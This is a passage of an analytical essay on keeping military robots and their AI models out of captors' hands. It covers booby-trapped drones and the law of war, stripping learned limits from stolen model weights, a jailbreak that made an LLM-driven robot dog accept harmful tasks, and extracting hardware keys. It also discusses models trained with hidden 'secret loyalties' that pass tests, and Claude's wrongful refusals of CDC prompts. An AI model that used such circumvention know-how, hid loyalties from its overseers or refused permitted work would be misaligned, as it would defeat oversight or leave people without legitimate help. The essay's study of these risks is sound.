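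Explosives can also destroy the hardware. Ukrainian bomb-disposal specialists reported finding a Russian Molniya strike drone about 40 kilometres from the front with an extra charge attached to its Starlink satellite internet terminal. The drone's main warhead had not gone off. Euromaidan Press' *Downed drone = safe?* says the charge was meant to explode if the main warhead failed. *Russia Booby Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access*, from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, says it was meant to keep Ukrainian intelligence from examining the terminal. The protection failed in this case, since the specialists found both the charge and the terminal.

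Some reports concern explosives hidden in supplies rather than in captured machines. Khomenko, in *Russian Soldiers Killed by Rigged Fiber-Optic Cables Intended for FPV Drones*, reported a Russian Telegram channel's claim that booby-trapped cable spools had killed at least two soldiers. The NZ Herald reported a similar claim in Russian state media about goggles for drone pilots, on which Ukraine had not commented. Both claims come from the alleged victim's side. If they are true, the soldiers received the rigged equipment through their own supply chain.

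### The law on booby traps

The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts mines, booby traps and similar devices. It binds more than 100 states, including Russia, Ukraine, the United States, China and Israel. Iran, which has captured several American drones, has not joined. Customary law, which binds every state, also prohibits booby traps attached to objects likely to attract civilians.

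Under the protocol, a booby trap is a device designed or adapted to kill or injure, which goes off unexpectedly when someone disturbs an apparently harmless object or "performs an apparently safe act". A charge that destroys a robot's computer on impact, or after a set time, does not normally fit this definition, because nobody has to touch anything to set it off. A charge that explodes when someone opens the case probably does. Its owner would have a weak defence in arguing that he meant to destroy only the electronics if he knew that the person's hands would be next to the charge.

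Whether a fallen drone looks harmless depends on who finds it. A soldier would be wary of a strike drone with its warhead still attached, but a villager might see only a satellite dish in a field, especially if the warhead had broken off in the crash.

The protocol restricts booby traps without banning them outright. It forbids using them against civilians or indiscriminately, and attaching them to the dead or wounded, medical equipment, food or children's toys, among other things. It also prohibits devices that look like harmless portable objects but were specifically designed and built to contain explosives. Rigged goggles closely resemble such devices, though lawyers could dispute whether the rule covers ordinary goggles that someone altered later.

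In towns and villages where no ground fighting is taking place or about to start, an army may use booby traps only on or close to a military objective, or with protection for civilians such as fences, warning signs or sentries. A booby-trapped drone shot down 40 kilometres from the front may well land in such a village. Its owner could argue that the drone is itself a military objective, in which case this rule would give the villagers little protection.

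Other duties are harder to avoid. An army must record where it has placed booby traps and clear them from territory it controls once active hostilities end, but it cannot record where a jammed drone will fall. It must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, which under the protocol includes considering alternatives. A charge that may kill whoever picks up the wreck is difficult to justify if encryption and erasure would keep the enemy from learning anything useful.

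Wrecks are dangerous even when nobody has rigged them. In about 10% of Jajcay's sorties, the drone hit its target but the warhead did not explode. By his figures, enemy jamming would have brought down drones elsewhere in about another 31% of sorties, many of them presumably still armed. A separate protocol on explosive remnants of war, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, covers the clearance of ordinary unexploded weapons.

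Booby traps make that clearance slower and more dangerous. Disposal teams have to treat every wreck as a possible trap, and ordinary civilians have no training in recognising one. Soldiers who clear wrecks are lawful targets, but civilian deminers doing the same work are not. Nobody knows how many people these traps have hurt, partly because casualty records may list the cause only as a drone, a mine or unexploded ordnance.

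### Ranking the measures

Armies have not published how often any of these measures succeeds, so the table ranks them from most to least protective based on how each one works.

| Measure | Protection gained | Risk to bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruct charge that does not depend on handling | Very high if it works, because it can destroy data and hardware together | High near people, and lasting if the charge fails |
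| Encryption and access codes | High for software and data, but none for the hardware | None |
| Data erasure | High for stored data if it starts in time | None |
| Software that disables the robot | Moderate, because a captor can replace the electronics | Very low |
| Booby trap | Uncertain, and lower once captors expect it | Very high, and lasting |

The self-destruct charge offers the most protection, but the risk to bystanders makes it a poor choice for a robot that works near homes. It is easier to justify on an aircraft that will come down at sea, though even there it may add little protection if the software is already encrypted and the enemy can copy the hardware from other wrecks. On a ground robot, a charge small enough to spare bystanders may destroy the computer but leave the machine gun usable.

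Booby traps are the worst way to protect a robot from capture, in terms of both security and restraint. A trap may kill or frighten off the first few people who open a robot, but experienced specialists learn to look for it, while villagers do not. It also undermines the robot's other restraints. Even if a robot holds its fire when someone approaches it on a road at dusk, a charge inside its case would kill whoever opened it, whether that person was an enemy or someone stealing the battery.

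Encryption, access codes and erasure work well together and hurt nobody. They also weaken the case for letting a robot shoot to avoid capture, as in the invented example of the roadside posts. An army that used these protections on the road would still lose a captured robot's motors and battery, and its gun too unless the gun had a separate lock.

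## 2023–2026: Robots run by large AI models

Since 2023, a captured robot may also contain a general-purpose AI model. That July, Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a vision-language-action model that takes a camera image and a plain-language instruction and works out a robot arm's next small movement. Its developers had trained it on text and images from the web as well as recordings of robots at work. It could therefore follow instructions nobody had demonstrated, such as picking up a toy dinosaur when asked for the extinct animal.

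Such a model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives the right outputs. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion weights. Arkin's governor kept its prohibitions in a list that a person could read and correct, but a trained model stores any limits it has learned in the same weights as the robot's skills, and no part of them can be read as a rule against shooting civilians.

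### Limits learned in training

Developers teach a model limits by giving it many examples of requests and rewarding the responses they want, including refusals. Before robots of this kind existed, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) called for ways to train weapons with the right doctrine "baked in", so that they would behave properly in settings as different as a peacetime exercise and the escort of an enemy envoy to a peace conference. Klincewicz objected to coded rules because no programmer can list every such situation. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of funerals may recognise a funeral that no rule describes.

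A robot run by a large AI model will also make mistakes. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared AI models' judgements about what a robot should do with people's judgements. The best result came from a model with a written set of principles to consult, which agreed with people 84.3% of the time and so disagreed about one time in six. The questions were about civilian robots.

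Learned limits are even weaker against someone who tries to get around them. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues got a commercial robot dog to accept every harmful task they tried, without access to its model's weights. The robot refused such tasks when they asked directly.

Mission rules are harder to change in a trained model than in the US Navy's Aegis ship defence system. Feldman and colleagues described how, before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors agrees on packages of automatic behaviour for Aegis, which the captain can then activate. With a trained model, new rules of engagement require either more training and testing, or a written instruction that the model may misinterpret and a hijacker may replace.

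Capture is more serious because the captor may get the model's weights. With these, the captor can remove the limits the model learned in training and keep most of its abilities. Vanderelst and Winfield's reversed robot could only mislead a player in one simple game, but a captor could give a general-purpose model new tasks in plain language.

The captors can also copy the model's weights. In the invented example of the roadside posts, each reused robot caused two deaths, so if captors ran a stolen model in ten robots, one capture could lead to 20 deaths. Shooting civilians to prevent the capture would then save lives on balance once the chance of hostile reuse passed about 3%, down from 27%. The captors would need nine more robot bodies, and the shooting would be no more lawful, but an army would be under much more pressure to allow it.

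Feldman and colleagues warned that if a robot's makers started from a publicly available model, an enemy could download the original and look for weaknesses without capturing anything. Many of those weaknesses would probably remain in the robot, because adapting a model to a new task changes only a small part of it. Feldman's team recommended using several different models for the same job, so that an enemy who obtained one could not rely on it to predict the others.

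A small verified program between the model and the gun would still restrain a remote hijacker who controlled only the model, but it would not stop someone who captured the robot from taking the model's weights.

### Four ways to protect the weights

One defence is to train the model so that its limits are harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of tampering, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) retested this method and another, and found that small changes in the attack defeated both. It warned that such tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

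Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out texts relevant to biological weapons. These models withstood up to 10,000 training steps meant to restore the knowledge, over ten times as many as with earlier methods, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it along with a question.

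This suits subjects that a robot doesn't need to know about. A supply robot can do its job without learning to aim a weapon. An armed robot must be able to aim at people, and it would use the same skill for a lawful shot and a massacre. Its designers can't leave out knowledge of civilians either, because the robot needs it to recognise and spare them.

The third defence is hardware that keeps the weights encrypted, but the processor has to decrypt them to run the model. Some server processors have protected areas that hide data even from the computer's owner. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company reported in *TEE.fail* that they had extracted secret keys from such areas in current Intel and AMD processors. They needed physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000. Both manufacturers say these features do not cover physical attacks,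 but anyone who captures a robot has physical access to it. The researchers tested servers, and a military robot may be better protected, for example by a case that erases the keys when someone opens it, but armies do not publish how well such cases work.

Finally, the owner can keep the model on a remote server, so that anyone who captures the robot does not get the model's weights. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, presented in March 2025, runs its main model in a data centre and a smaller part on the robot. The main model responds in under 160 milliseconds, and the full delay from camera image to movement is about a quarter of a second. Because each response contains several movements, the robot can act 50 times a second. The largest version of RT-2, which also ran remotely, could act only one to three times a second.

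These speeds depend on a working link, which can be jammed. In June 2025 DeepMind released a version that runs entirely on the robot, for places with a poor connection or none, but recommended using an online service to check whether instructions were safe. In a military robot, jamming would then remove part of the restraint, as with Vanderelst and Winfield's server check, unless the gun locked whenever the robot couldn't reach the service.

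| Defence | Measured result | Main weakness in an armed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Training that makes limits harder to remove | Survived hundreds of steps in its developers' tests, but not in later ones | A captor has time to keep trying |
| Leaving knowledge out of the training data | Withstood up to 10,000 steps | The robot needs the knowledge that makes it dangerous |
| Encrypted or tamper-resistant hardware | Researchers extracted keys from server processors with cheap equipment | The captor has the hardware, and results for military hardware are secret |
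| Model on a remote server | About a quarter of a second from image to movement | Jamming cuts the robot off from the model |

A sensible design for the robot on the road would keep the large model on a server and a small driving program on board. Without a link to the server, the robot could still back away from the four villagers. If they caught it anyway, the only software they would get is the driving program, which armies could accept losing.

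### Security of commercial walking and humanoid robots

Robots already on sale have had much more basic weaknesses. In September 2025, IEEE Spectrum reported a flaw that security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had found in four robots from the Chinese company Unitree, the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. Someone nearby could take complete control of a robot, which could then automatically spread the attack to other Unitree robots within range. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

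In 2025, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics and his colleagues found that the G1 sent data about its condition to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner. On a battlefield, even a routine message like this could reveal to an outsider that the robot was switched on.

These were ordinary software flaws, unrelated to the limits learned in training. But an intruder with complete control can command the motors directly, so the model's refusals no longer affect what the robot does.

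Militaries use or test four-legged robots. American air bases have used robots from Ghost Robotics, which sells to armed forces, for patrols. In 2023 US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from the back of a Unitree Go1, and in May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers in Cambodia exercising with a robot dog carrying a rifle. Humanoids are at an earlier stage. Time reported in March 2026 that the American company Foundation had sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine, but there is no good public evidence that a humanoid has fought anywhere.

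Unitree was one of six robot makers that pledged in October 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots and asked customers not to arm them either. The Marines' test shows that such a pledge does little to bind buyers, so a supplier that wants to keep some control over how its robots are used needs at least a contract.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had such a contract. Its language model, Claude, is not known to run any armed robot, but the company's dispute with the US defence department was partly about whether a supplier may forbid using its model in autonomous weapons.

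American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Claude's developer, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, among other uses. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

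Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also said dropping the limits would contradict its values. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

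Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. His spokesman Sean Parnell said that month that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reported. The department denied wanting the weapons that Anthropic feared, so the two sides were arguing mainly about who should decide.

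Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, had a more practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. If Michael's account is right, his objection is strong, because soldiers under attack cannot wait for a company to grant an exception.

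In November 2026, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic would not allow battlefield management or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restriction he described is much broader than the two limits in the court record.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. His formal decisions of 3 March relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

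### What the courts decided

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising the government, denied it a fair hearing beforehand and misapplied the first of the two laws, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The court stressed that the department remained free to choose its suppliers.

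The department had first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The evidence contradicted this. A model does not change once the department has installed it, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The department then argued that the company might deliver a sabotaged update.

This second argument succeeded in the other case, where the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the second law. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It was enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills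 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges also cited Claude's past refusals of government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

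The two rulings can stand together because they apply different laws. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it, but the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic is void. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The full court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December.

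The majority's technical worry is reasonable but applies to every supplier, because a buyer cannot read a model's weights to check for hidden behaviour. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on a loss of trust in the company. If a supplier states its limits openly, the buyer can at least test for them or go elsewhere. Neither court decided whether an AI model is reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon.

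### Who should hold the limit

A company that supplies an AI model knows the model's failures better than most buyers do, so there is good reason to listen when it calls a use unsafe. But the company is unelected and can't see the battlefield. It is also easy to replace. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the government broke with Anthropic. A supplier's limit on how its model is used protects civilians only while the army has no equally good alternative, or every alternative supplier insists on the same limit.

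A commander knows the mission and can answer for it in court, so it makes sense for the commander to decide when a lawful attack should go ahead. The state can set limits that bind every commander and supplier, as the American directive and the proposed treaty would. Both arrangements fail if the person giving an unlawful order controls the state, and the only remaining obstacle may then be the soldiers, or the robots that have replaced them.

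Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and soldiers have sometimes refused. An army of obedient machines would remove the need for soldiers' cooperation. Davidson and colleagues wanted AI developers and governments to build systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. They also warned of secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person's interests and hide this in tests. This is much the same technical problem as the sabotaged update the Pentagon feared, except that the saboteur might be inside the government.

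In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued that the law should give AI agents duties of their own, so that an agent would refuse an illegal order even from the person it works for. They called agents without such limits "AI henchmen". Their case is strongest inside government, where many limits on power work partly because officials can object, resign or refuse.

Refusal matters more with machines than with people because copies of a model behave alike. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 soldiers has a 10% chance of refusing to fire on a parliament. About 100 would probably refuse, which might be enough to make the others hesitate. A thousand robots running the same model would probably all refuse or all fire. Using several different models, as Feldman and colleagues suggested for security, would make both outcomes less likely.

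### The objection that refusal makes a force unreliable

Consistency also makes wrongful refusals dangerous. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its contractors to correct this. A similar refusal in combat might stop every robot in a unit at once, and soldiers could die as a result.

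An illegal seizure of power can also be hard to recognise. Governments sometimes have lawful reasons to send troops into their own capital, and in a real crisis two people may both claim to be the lawful president. A robot has to judge an order within minutes, even when legal scholars may disagree about whether it is lawful. An enemy could also exploit the rule by forging evidence of a coup so that an army's robots stood down during an invasion.

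These are good reasons to keep the rule narrow. Soldiers already have a duty to disobey plainly criminal orders, and armies still function. A robot could apply a similar standard, refusing to fire on a legislature or detain judges but leaving disputed questions of law to people. It could refuse without switching sides or shutting down, by locking its gun, continuing to move and reporting the order to more than one authority. Few such orders would arise on a foreign battlefield, so the rule would seldom interfere with ordinary fighting. Exercises could show how often it did so by mistake.

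The objection is stronger against robots that make broad moral judgements. A robot that refused any operation its model classified as unjust would replace the decisions of an elected government with those of whoever trained the model.

### A robot hardened for its owner

A robot's ability to refuse orders protects against an insider only if the insider cannot remove it. Most of the security measures that keep an enemy out do not prevent an insider from removing it, because they give control to the owner. The owner signs the updates and holds the encryption keys, and the robot rejects commands from anyone else. A general who controls those keys can install a model that never refuses, and the robot will accept it as genuine.

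The Anthropic case shows that such protection can shut out even the supplier. Anthropic could not change or stop Claude on the department's systems, and it had no technical means of enforcing its terms there. The version for national security users kept a record of risky requests, but Anthropic could not read the record, and the monitoring software could not intervene. Any refusals the model had learned in training would still have had some effect, but the ban on autonomous weapons was only a promise in a contract. For security, an army should want its suppliers to have this little access, but it also meant that Anthropic could not have stopped the department from breaking the promise or directly detected a breach.

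An owner who wants to remove the limits is in the same position as a captor, with some advantages. The owner has the model weights, the hardware and legitimate credentials, can order engineers to help, and doesn't need to hurry. A safeguard that a skilled captor can defeat in a month won't stop a defence ministry that owns the robot.

Some protection is possible if no single person can change a robot's basic prohibitions. Changes could require signatures from both the ministry and a court or parliamentary body, while commanders kept control of ordinary missions. The robot would need hardware that rejected any model without both signatures, and outside inspectors would have to check that hardware before a crisis. A determined government could still build new robots or replace the hardware, but doing so would take time and the help of many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others.

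Dividing the keys could delay an urgent correction in wartime, but the principle behind Arkin's override would help. One officer could add a prohibition, while removing one would require a second signature. A disloyal officer acting alone could then disarm the robots but not make them attack the parliament.
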